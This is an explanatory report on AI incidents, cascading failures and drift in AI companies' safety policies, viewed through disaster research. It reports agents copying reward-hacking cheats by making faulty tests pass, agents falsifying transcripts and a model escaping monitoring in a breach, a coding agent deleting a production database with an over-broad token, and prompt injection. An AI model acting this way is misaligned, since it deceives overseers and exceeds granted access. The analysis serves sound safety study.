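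Very little of this appears in the database's own summary. According to *Incident 28* in the AI Incident Database, "a modified algorithm" caused the volatility. The longer description is mostly about Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader. US prosecutors charged him in 2015 with placing orders he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty. The labels for possible technical causes are "overfitting", which means fitting a model too closely to past data, and "gaming vulnerability". Several of the linked articles give a more complete account, and one from 2011 begins with the market makers who stopped trading. But a coder who read only the description and labels would find a single failure in one algorithm.

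### Failures inside AI systems

Much trading software in 2010 followed fixed rules, so some people would not call it AI. Many newer products connect several AI components. A typical one searches a company's documents, passes what it finds to a language model, and lets the model use tools such as a calendar or a payment system.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 reports of failures in systems like these, 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies that shared them anonymously. The two researchers separately coded where each failure began, how it spread, how long it took to detect and what caused it. They then grouped the incidents into 23 types of failure in five categories: retrieval (38 incidents), generation (31), tools (29), orchestration (the software that coordinates the parts, 28) and integration (the exchange of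 data between the parts, 24).

In 34 percent of the incidents, a failure in one component grew as it passed through others. In 8 of 10 incidents that involved timeouts, one slow tool cut the whole system's output by 60 to 80 percent within minutes. Other failures spread more slowly. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new model but left the old model to process users' questions. The search component began returning irrelevant documents, and the language model turned them into fluent answers for nine days, until a user complained.

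Engineers had plenty of time to stop the second failure but didn't know about it. Paul and Nandy call this *silent degradation*, in which a system passes all its health checks while producing wrong results. They found it in 51 percent of incidents, and detecting it took an average of 4.2 days, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. The health checks had the same weakness as the indicator light at Three Mile Island, because they showed that each part was running but not whether it was doing its job.

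The researchers also built a test system with six components and deliberately introduced faults. Without protection, a fault reached an average of 3.8 components. With *circuit breakers*, which cut off a component after repeated errors and send a standard fallback reply, the average fell to 0.4. Circuit breakers are similar to the exchange's five-second pause. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small system and from faults the researchers chose.

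The 34 percent figure doesn't measure how common cascades are among AI incidents in general. Paul and Nandy accepted only systems with at least two AI components, so their sample excludes failures of a single model on its own. They also excluded outside causes, such as a cloud provider's outage, unless the system had amplified them. If one AI incident in ten involved a qualifying system, and no other incident cascaded, cascades would make up about 3 percent of all incidents. The true share of incidents involving such systems is unknown.

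Many of the 150 incidents would probably not count as AI incidents under the OECD's definition, since a problem was included if users noticed it or an alert reached the engineer on call. In one, a program kept retrying a failed request over a weekend and ran up a $2,400 bill. The coding looks fairly reliable, with a kappa of 0.84, but that was after the researchers had reconciled their disagreements in two rounds. They give no separate kappa for whether a failure had spread.

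### Ordinary outages

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. Most of the faults were of kinds that also occur on large websites. The software that runs the models caused 60 percent of the incidents, mostly because requests took too long or the system ran out of resources. Infrastructure problems such as bad machines and faulty deployment settings caused 20 percent, wrong settings for a particular model caused 16 percent, and operational problems such as badly configured alerts caused 4 percent.

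Only 6 of the 156 incidents affected more than one endpoint (an address through which customers reach a model). Ranganathan and colleagues take this as a sign of effective containment.

| | Paul and Nandy | Ranganathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Incidents** | 150 | 156 |
| **Systems** | Two or more connected AI components | One company's service for running models |
| **Largest category** | Retrieval, 25% | Software that runs the models, 60% |
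| **Kappa** | 0.84, after two rounds of reconciliation | 0.89, from relabeling 31 incidents |
| **Evidence of spread** | 34% grew through other components | 4% affected more than one endpoint |

The last row compares different things. A failure could pass through several components behind one endpoint, and Ranganathan and colleagues would still count it as contained. They also gave each incident a single cause, choosing the first one in the incident summary when there were several candidates, so their labels cannot show a chain of causes. And they studied incidents rated 2 or 2.5 on a scale where 0 is the most critical. An outage that spread across many services might have been rated 0 or 1, and so been excluded. Still, the results suggest that engineers can keep many failures local by separating the parts of a system, as Perrow recommended in 2012.

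### When agents copy a cheat

AI agents can also influence each other through what they write. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments, each with its design and predictions registered in advance. Every agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass all the tests. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by having its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

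In most of the team experiments, agents could open a file of code their teammates had submitted. An automatic check had marked each submission as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it did not, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work.

These are some of the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
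| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no label and a teammate's warning | 20% |

The rows come from several experiments with somewhat different conditions, so small differences between them mean little. But the effect of an accepted cheat is far too large to be an artifact of the design, and it also appeared in every other OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

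Agents may copy a cheat because its acceptance looks like permission or because the cheat shows them a method that works, and there is evidence for both. Agents copied the same code much more readily when it was labeled "accepted" than when it was labeled "rejected", and they often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. But many agents also copied cheats labeled "rejected", which is hard to explain by permission alone.

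Permission also mattered before agents had anything to copy. In one experiment, a third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions that said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents without it.

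This laboratory experiment resembles normalization of deviance. One agent broke a rule, the system accepted the result, and later agents treated the acceptance as a reason to break the rule too. That last step is the moving baseline, which is missing from the published record of the Hugging Face breach. But Vaughan's engineers shifted their standard over years of flights and formal reviews, while the agents usually needed only one accepted cheat and had no long run of harmless results to reassure them. The approval also came from a faulty test that nobody had thought about.

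Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one programming problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three more rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. On a second problem, no agent copied the cheat. Cheating can therefore spread through a large group, but whether it does may depend heavily on the task.

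Cheating carried over to new work only when the earlier case was in the same conversation. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70 percent of agents cheated on a new problem in that conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with no honest way to pass. This situation is unusual, though some of OpenAI's tasks in the Hugging Face case may also have been impossible. The total of 20,111 agents overstates the breadth of the evidence, because about 16,000 ran on one model and some were counted again in each round. But the experiments randomly varied what agents saw, so they show that one agent's violation can cause another's. This makes them better evidence of a causal link than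 almost any incident record. The spread is still simpler than the interactions between different failures that Perrow had in mind, because it is one failure copied many times.

### When each agent leaves safety to another

A group of agents can also do harm when no failure spreads. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95 percent target, would have brought the average to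 at least $1,445.

Teams tended to produce programs that saved money but caught fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's program did. The gap in the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore cannot tell from tests of a single agent, or from one team task, how a team will behave on another task.

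Srinivasan and colleagues explain much of the gap by *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams were less likely than single agents to do these things. Across all the models, single agents outscored teams by 24 points on the sepsis task, a difference that shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for the three behaviors.

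That adjustment is weaker evidence than it looks. The model that labeled the transcripts had access to each program's results, which could have introduced the hindsight bias that Fischhoff found in people. Its instructions were to resist this bias and quote evidence for every label. Runs in which an agent tried to fix the program may also have differed from the others in other ways. On the news task, the same behaviors explained the gap consistently for only one model.

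The tests of remedies are better evidence, because the researchers changed the teams and measured the results. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the authority to change anyone's code, raised the score on the sepsis task by 26 points. A document of safety requirements for the whole system raised it by 15 points, apparently by making agents more cautious rather than by changing who took responsibility. Using both raised it by 32 points and worked most reliably across tasks.

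Several equally plausible remedies did not reliably help. These included having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety. A group chat helped some models, but not consistently. That result is consistent with Vaid's finding that warnings in a chat reduce cheating, because those warnings named the problem, while in the sepsis teams an agent first had to notice that there was one.

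The study covers only Claude models, and two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Its tasks also force a choice between safety and business goals, so its results probably overstate how often teams would behave badly in ordinary work.

The sepsis teams fit the cascade pattern poorly, because someone classifying the case might not find one failure that caused the next. Each programmer could deliver a working module while nobody checked whether the assembled program would miss sick patients. This is closer to what happened on the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, where each crew member assumed that someone else had dealt with the bow doors.

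### Are cascades rare, or just hard to see?

Nobody has published a count of cascades in the AI Incident Database. The nearest substitute is the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which puts 22 percent of the database's incidents under failures and limitations of AI systems. That category includes a label for risks from several agents interacting, but according to the repository, the overwhelming majority of incidents in the category are labeled "lack of capability or robustness". This is only weak evidence that recorded cascades are rare, because a language model assigns the labels from reports that vary in detail, and a cascade that began with one unreliable component could easily be labeled "lack of capability or robustness".

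Connected agents are more prominent in incident collections that focus on them. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examined 22 incidents in which agents went beyond their limits, and 7 of them involved several agents. The sample is small and specially chosen, and an incident can involve several agents without one agent's failure causing another's.

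Failures that spread are rare in the databases, surely in part because they are rare in reality. Malicious actors account for 35 percent of the incidents in the MIT tracker, and most of those are frauds, scams or targeted manipulation. A scammer with a cloned voice needs only one tool and one victim, so there is no other component or agent for a failure to spread to.

AI agents are also new, so there has been little time for cascades among them to accumulate. *The CASE Framework* (2026) assembled 62 documented failures of AI agents, of which only 14 happened before 2025, 37 in 2025, and 11 between January and July 2026. If cascades are rare in the records mainly because agents were connected only recently, they should become more common as companies deploy more agents together. The lower count for 2026 doesn't support this prediction, but it doesn't refute it either, because reports often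 appear months after an incident.

When an AI system itself fails, limited visibility probably matters at least as much, because the public databases rely mostly on news reports. A journalist can see that a chatbot gave a customer a wrong answer, but usually can't see that someone rebuilt a search index nine days earlier. Even the company's engineers may not know that until they investigate.

Paul and Nandy found cascades in a third of their incidents because they had engineers' explanations of what went wrong. Their sample favored cascades, so the share among all AI system failures is probably much lower. But it is unlikely to be as low as the public labels imply, since the database attributes even the Flash Crash, which a government investigated, to one modified algorithm.

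## Are AI developers already showing the early stages?

Drift and suppression begin inside an organization, often long before there is an incident for a journalist to report. Some authors have therefore looked for their early stages in AI companies instead of in the databases. The most sustained attempt is the September 2026 paper by Barkett and colleagues, who argue that the organizations building AI face the same pressures as NASA and Boeing did, however capable their models become.

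### Four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues look for four mechanisms, three of which come from Vaughan's work: production pressure, false assurance from past success, and structural secrecy. They add the *erosion of independent oversight*, in which a regulator comes to trust the company it regulates and stops checking for itself, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

As evidence of production pressure, they point to competition among a few leading companies and the rivalry between the United States and China. Few people would dispute this pressure. But they also claim that the burden of proof has shifted, as it did at NASA, so that anyone who wants to delay a release has to justify the delay. Three of the four works they cite for this claim date from 2014 to 2018: a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mathematical model of an AI arms race and a paper on the rhetoric of such a race. These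 three may have predicted the pressure, but they cannot show how anyone at a company in the 2020s handled a particular doubt. The reply that OpenAI's executives reportedly gave to two employees who worried about monitoring is better evidence.

Barkett and colleagues argue that false assurance comes from benchmark scores and from earlier releases that caused no catastrophe. In their account, each such release makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next model. That would be the moving baseline, the sign missing from most of the records examined so far. However, they support the claim with general works on AI evaluation, not with a decision that someone justified by past success. They also cite the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained slightly differently. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after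 the Hugging Face breach*, he said OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it underestimated what the model could do. Complacency about older models may have led to that mistake, but Pachocki's explanation does not establish that it did.

The evidence offered for structural secrecy is that safety researchers left and said publicly that their companies put products first. This is weak evidence, because a researcher who resigns over a company's priorities is usually objecting to its leaders' decisions rather than claiming that information never reached them. Much stronger evidence comes from OpenAI's own account of the breach, in which the leaders of incident response did not know about the agents' message board.

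Barkett and colleagues consider weak oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four mechanisms. It is public knowledge that AI companies write their own safety policies, run most of the tests, judge the results, and employ many of the people who would know how to check them. "Erosion" is a poor name for this because governments had very little oversight of these companies to begin with. Outside oversight has grown since then, as California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules on publishing plans for managing catastrophic risks.

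The paper offers no "smoking gun", because the full record of a drift exists only after the disaster. It acknowledges that the same resignations and policy changes would also fit organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. It adds that people in AI talk about these risks far more than people at NASA or Boeing did, and that engineers could measure an eroded O-ring but often can't tell whether a model's odd behavior is an anomaly.

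### "It worked last time"

In an essay quoted in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger makes a narrower claim about companies that let language models take actions with real consequences. The models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker has hidden instructions in something the model reads, which is known as *prompt injection*. Usually nothing goes wrong, he argues, so vendors and their customers mistake the absence of a successful attack for security, and some stop having a person check the results because "it worked last time".

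This closely matches Vaughan's sequence, including the moving baseline, and would be easier to test than a claim about a whole company's culture. A company's records should show when it stopped asking people to approve an agent's actions, and whether it did so after measuring an improvement in the model or after a few months without incidents. Fewer checks might be reasonable if the model had measurably improved. The passages Willison quotes name no company and give no dates, so for now the claim is a plausible hypothesis.

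### Does AI need a new safety science?

Kroll and colleagues think disaster research is useful for understanding AI, even if the technology seems strange. In their view, surprising behavior usually means people do not understand a complex system well enough, which is an old problem in engineering. One of their examples is a badly formatted update to a popular security program that shut down computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

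They list six lessons from past disasters that they believe AI developers have not learned:

- *Poor risk perception.* Developers treat good benchmark scores as proof of safety.
- *Incentives.* Companies reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers cannot veto a launch.
- *Permanent rush.* Teams ship unfinished products that other people then depend on.
- *No bad news.* Managers sideline research into harms or send it through lawyers and publicists.
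- *Safe components do not make a safe system.* Developers add filters to a model instead of examining how people will use the whole product.
- *Kicking the can.* Companies leave responsibility with the user or worker who is supposed to catch the system's mistakes.

These descriptions of AI companies are general. The table they come from lists Facebook and Uber among past disasters but names no company in its column on AI systems. The paper's specific AI cases include Uber's fatal crash and a hospital algorithm that underestimated how sick Black patients were because it used past spending on their care to measure need. These cases show that the lessons apply to some AI products, but they don't show how many leading developers have failed to learn them.

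The Hugging Face breach supports what Kroll and colleagues say about organizations. It takes no new science to see the danger when staff let a run continue after an alert, or when their leaders do not know what other teams have found. But the paper also dismisses questions about risk "from AI" itself as a distraction from how the parts of real systems interact. That position is harder to defend after July 2026. OpenAI's models became more likely to break some rules during training, and agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. Older methods can describe those hazards, but someone still has to find out what a model has learned to do, which is not a problem with parts such as O-rings.

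Another of their cases suggests what drift might look like in a company's written rules. The risk department at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test, found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, and then changed core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and depositors started the run that destroyed it.

### How Anthropic changed its rules

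AI companies also have written rules for what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Barkett and colleagues propose a test based on how those rules change, but leave it for future research. Revisions should follow new safety information if a company is learning, and competitive events if it is normalizing risk. In the second case, the language should also become more permissive, and clauses that make allowances for competition should become entrenched. The results below come from a rough attempt at the test by a single coder, and the labels "loosened" and "tightened" are interpretations.

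Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A model that reached a certain level of capability would require a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The table is based on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the notes on the company's website.

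| Version | Loosened | Tightened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2.0**, Oct. 2024 | Six months between full tests, not three; no fixed set of tests | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; Anthropic must argue that a model is well short of each threshold | Frequent tests crowded out better ones; fixed tests may miss new risks |
| **2.1**, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New weapons threshold; more detail on safeguards | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
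| **2.2**, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing | Theft by a few employees is not the main threat |
| **3.0**, Feb. 2026 | Toughest safeguards become recommendations to the industry | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Unclear thresholds, slow governments, limits of acting alone |
| **3.1**, April 2026 | Nothing clear | Says explicitly that Anthropic may pause when the policy does not require it | Readers found the wording unclear |
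| **3.2**, April 2026 | Nothing | Anthropic's outside trustees can request reviews and must approve the reviewers | None in the changelog |
| **3.3**, May 2026 | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined | New weapons threshold fits the threat better |
| **3.4**, July 2026 | Fewer staff see unredacted risk reports; reports can leave out the last 30 days | Public reports must indicate redactions | Sensitive information in a growing company; avoiding rushed analysis |

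Five of the eight revisions loosened something, and four of those five also tightened something. Anthropic's website describes version 2.1 as a set of minor updates. Only the full changelog mentions that this version dropped a promise about future tests.

The October 2024 revision comes closest to Vaughan's sequence because Anthropic departed from a standard, formally reviewed the departure, accepted it and adopted a standard that allowed it. Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported several shortfalls. It had finished its latest tests three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and tests in one area had not been designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that the shortfalls posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility. It lengthened the interval between tests and dropped the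 fixed margin.

But three days is trivial, and a company that wanted to hide its lapses would not have published them. The margin is more troubling. Anthropic explained that nobody could yet confidently predict how far a model was from a dangerous threshold. That uncertainty may be a good reason to abandon a rule that staff cannot follow, but it is also a reason to be more careful.

In May 2025, Anthropic relaxed the ASL-3 security standard in Version 2.2. Its argument was reasonable, since the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, not from the few employees who might be able to steal one. But the timing raises a question, because Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards that month and so had to meet the standard.

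The biggest change came in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models had approached some thresholds without clearly passing them, that the US federal government had made little progress on AI safety, and that no company could meet the highest security standards alone. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently.

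Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until it matches them. In other situations, it says it would strongly consider pausing but does not promise to.

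Barkett and colleagues expect normalization to produce clauses like this one. Anthropic argues in its defense that if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The argument is serious, but Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. The company changed its rules in response to competition it expected rather than a particular rival's release.

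### How OpenAI changed its rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 had four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI policies, it limited the development and release of models based on their risk and created a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI replaced its earlier Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. The new version kept only the high and critical levels and no longer covered persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through other policies. In another allowance for competition, OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it first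 confirmed that the risks had changed and announced the adjustment publicly.

Critics noticed other gaps. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, says the two lower levels helped people compare models on a scale, though it concedes that they had arguably done nothing else. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the new version did not yet specify how OpenAI would respond to a critical capability. The new version required safeguards even during development but did not say which. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also lets the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Kroll and colleagues argue that letting people raise concerns does little unless the organization has agreed beforehand to treat those concerns as decisive.

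The gap mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On August 18 it said it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards. By September 1, the company had decided that Astra was its first model to meet the critical threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI therefore already had a model at the highest level of danger while it was still working out how to respond to that level.

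An announced rewrite can't be coded without its wording, but OpenAI's actions that August were stricter. Constantin reported that the company paused about two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. It also required a new kind of monitoring for reinforcement learning on its more capable models, which used roughly 20 percent extra computing power.

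### Learning, drift or convenience?

Judging by their own explanations, the companies seem to have made most of these revisions because they learned from experience. They cite ambiguous thresholds, rushed tests and a breach, and only Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's 2025 framework make much allowance for competitors. But companies choose which reasons to publish, and they would probably not admit to weakening a rule because of a rival.

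Comparing dates would not solve this, because AI companies release models so often. If rivals' major releases came at random, about once a month on average, about 63 percent of policy revisions would follow one within a month by chance alone. That would be about five of Anthropic's eight. A researcher would need many more revisions, and would have to decide which releases count as major before looking at the dates.

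New safety information does not rule out drift either. NASA's reviewers accepted O-ring erosion partly because a laboratory test had shown that a damaged ring could hold. A better way to check for drift would be to look at what people permitted because of the information.

The timing also suggests a third explanation that Barkett and colleagues' test leaves out. Both companies tended to revise a rule when it began to constrain them. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval after missing it, narrowed its security standard in the month the standard began to apply, and rewrote the whole policy when it could no longer easily rule out that a model had reached a threshold. OpenAI began its rewrite when it had a model near the critical level. People gain most by weakening a rule when they first have to follow it, which is also when they learn most about it.

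The direction of change is therefore more informative than the date. Anthropic loosened its promises in all three cases, although its reporting became more thorough. This is reasonable evidence that the company's commitments drifted, but not that its safeguards got worse, since Anthropic says it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure about a threshold. OpenAI became stricter in August 2026, but only after a breach that nobody could ignore.

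### What employees report

Barkett and colleagues suggest treating the accounts of departing staff as a second body of evidence, and name Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders. They write that several researchers who left describe standards gradually eroding as one release after another caused no visible harm. Such testimony could show the baseline moving, which company documents do not. But all three worked at OpenAI, so their agreement is weak evidence about other developers. Former colleagues may also have influenced one another, and employees who are satisfied with their company's safety work have less reason to resign in public.

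Such resignations also suggest that at least some staff had not accepted the danger as normal. That resembles the eve of the Challenger launch, when engineers were worried and the outcome depended on whether managers would act.

A dispute in August 2026 shows how hard it can be to check reports about a company's safety work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, only weeks after the breach. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams hold these responsibilities. This arrangement could create structural secrecy if nobody combines the staff's findings. Jain's position may prevent that, but an organization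 chart can't show whether it does.

The OECD incident database entry *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* classifies the reported closure as an AI hazard. Its AI-generated summary states as fact that OpenAI dissolved the team and does not mention the denial.

### Delays, disclosures and outside reviews

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This puts the burden of proof on those who want to release the model, whereas Vaughan found that at NASA it fell on those who wanted to delay a launch.

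But the delay may have hurt Anthropic less than it seems. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates and that its shares rose on the news. Anthropic paused the general release of new models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents happened during testing, so a later release date would not have prevented them. OpenAI's pauses in August dealt with that danger more directly because they affected training.

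Both companies have also published detailed accounts of their agents' misbehavior, which is some evidence that they don't routinely suppress bad news. But OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach only after Hugging Face had announced it, and Anthropic began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure. Reforms after an accident are weak evidence of how an organization worked before it, and they may not last, as when NASA made reforms after losing the shuttle Challenger but later lost Columbia.

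Outside review bears more directly on structural secrecy and weak oversight. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, and that he wants the law to require them across the industry. These evaluators could see the ordinary exceptions and closed reports that never reach a database. But Kroll and colleagues warn that critics inside an organization may only give the appearance of scrutiny if they lack independence, information, protection from retaliation or influence over decisions.

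Anthropic also plans to have a policy on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The six-week delay is due to end at about the same time. If a rival releases a stronger model before then and Anthropic still waits, normalization would be a poor explanation of Anthropic's behavior. If Anthropic instead responds by releasing its model without showing what has become safer, that would be a sign of drift under Barkett and colleagues' test.

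## Which recorded AI harms do the templates fail to describe?

Drift, suppression and cascades describe how organizations cause harm unintentionally, so they don't fit the many incidents in the databases in which someone intended the harm.

The AI Incident Database publishes automatic labels from the MIT AI Risk Repository for 988 of its incidents. Of these, 416 (42 percent) are labeled intentional and 560 unintentional. The "intentional" label is broad. It covers at least 127 incidents in which an AI, rather than a person, is labeled as the main cause, which can mean that someone built the system to deceive or discriminate.

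Booth (2026), a reporter at *Time*, wrote that deepfake scams and delusions brought on by chatbots had been rising steadily in the database. These are among the harms that fit the templates worst. A scammer has no safety standards that could slip, and a delusion can develop over months of conversation without any event that an investigator could call the accident.

### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, offers a better way to estimate how much of the database the templates could cover. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Hoffmann is a researcher, had already annotated more than 200 incidents from the database, tracing the events that led from the use of an AI system to the harm. Hoffmann found six recurring patterns, or mechanisms, in these chains of events. Because the incidents were not a random sample, Hoffmann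 then sorted a random 200 to check that the six mechanisms still fit.

Of those 200 incidents, 89 involved an AI failure, by far the most common mechanism, and 48 involved deliberate harm. For the deliberate harms, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built one to cause harm. An incident could have several mechanisms, and most incidents came from unintentional ones.

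The last column of this table is an interpretation, and Hoffmann does not apply the templates.

| Mechanism | Example | Could a template apply? |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm by design** | Apps that make fake nude images of real people | Rarely, because the harm is the purpose |
| **Misuse** | State-sponsored hackers using ChatGPT for phishing | Only to a developer that tolerated known abuse |
| **Attacks on AI systems** | Prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards | Sometimes: drift in checks, or a cascade through connected tools |
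| **AI failures** | An algorithm that wrongly cut disabled people's care | Often: any of the three |
| **Failures of human oversight** | Reviewers who trusted faulty voice recognition | Often: drift in checking, or barriers with a shared weakness |
| **Integration harm** | Scheduling software that gave Starbucks staff erratic hours | Sometimes: lost warnings, if staff complained |

The care algorithm is a good candidate for Turner's incubation period. Arkansas used it to decide how many hours of home care to give people with disabilities, and it drastically cut hours for many whose needs had not changed. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, producing incorrect results for more than 19 percent of recipients. People kept complaining, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Turner had also found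 officials dismissing complaints from outsiders.

The voice recognition case shows two barriers failing together. A testing company used the software to catch people who had hired someone to take an English exam for them. Over three years it flagged 97 percent of the recordings, which should have raised suspicion. Two employees had to agree before the company declared a flagged test invalid, yet they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government canceled thousands of visas. Hoffmann thinks the reviewers probably deferred to the software. If so, the second reviewer added little protection, because both had the same weakness.

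Many of the 89 AI failures may have been simple errors that involved no drift or lost warning. The figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on how many such incidents could fit the templates than to an estimate of how many do.

### Twelve failures between people and agents

Wang and colleagues classified what went wrong between an AI system and the people using or encountering it. They kept 695 incidents after screening. Two of the researchers described the breakdown in each of 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouped similar descriptions and revised the groups more than 16 times. This produced 12 types of failure, and the researchers' agreement on them, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93.

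They also recorded how much the system did on its own. Autonomy was low in 453 incidents, meaning a person was involved at each step, and high in the other 242. An incident could show more than one type of failure.

| Stage | Type of failure | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **During interaction** | Acting beyond what the user delegated | 261 | 91 |
| | Unclear where information came from | 224 | 40 |
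| | Unclear role, or unclear that it is an AI | 88 | 25 |
| | Too little control | 81 | 36 |
| | Too little visibility | 38 | 19 |
| **When something is wrong** | Error goes undetected | 152 | 38 |
| | No time to intervene | 60 | 54 |
| | Attempt to stop it or hand over fails | 42 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | 42 | 20 |
| **Over time** | Agent's behavior drifts | 56 | 13 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 5 |
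| | Old permissions extend to new tasks | 44 | 28 |

"No time to intervene" is close to Perrow's tight coupling. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in about nine seconds. The agent used an access token issued for managing web domains. No one had noticed that the token also gave it control over the database.

The "drift" in the table differs from Vaughan's. A Claude model ran an office vending business for three weeks, and customers kept persuading it to lower prices and give things away until the business went broke. The agent's behavior changed without any manager having to get used to the change.

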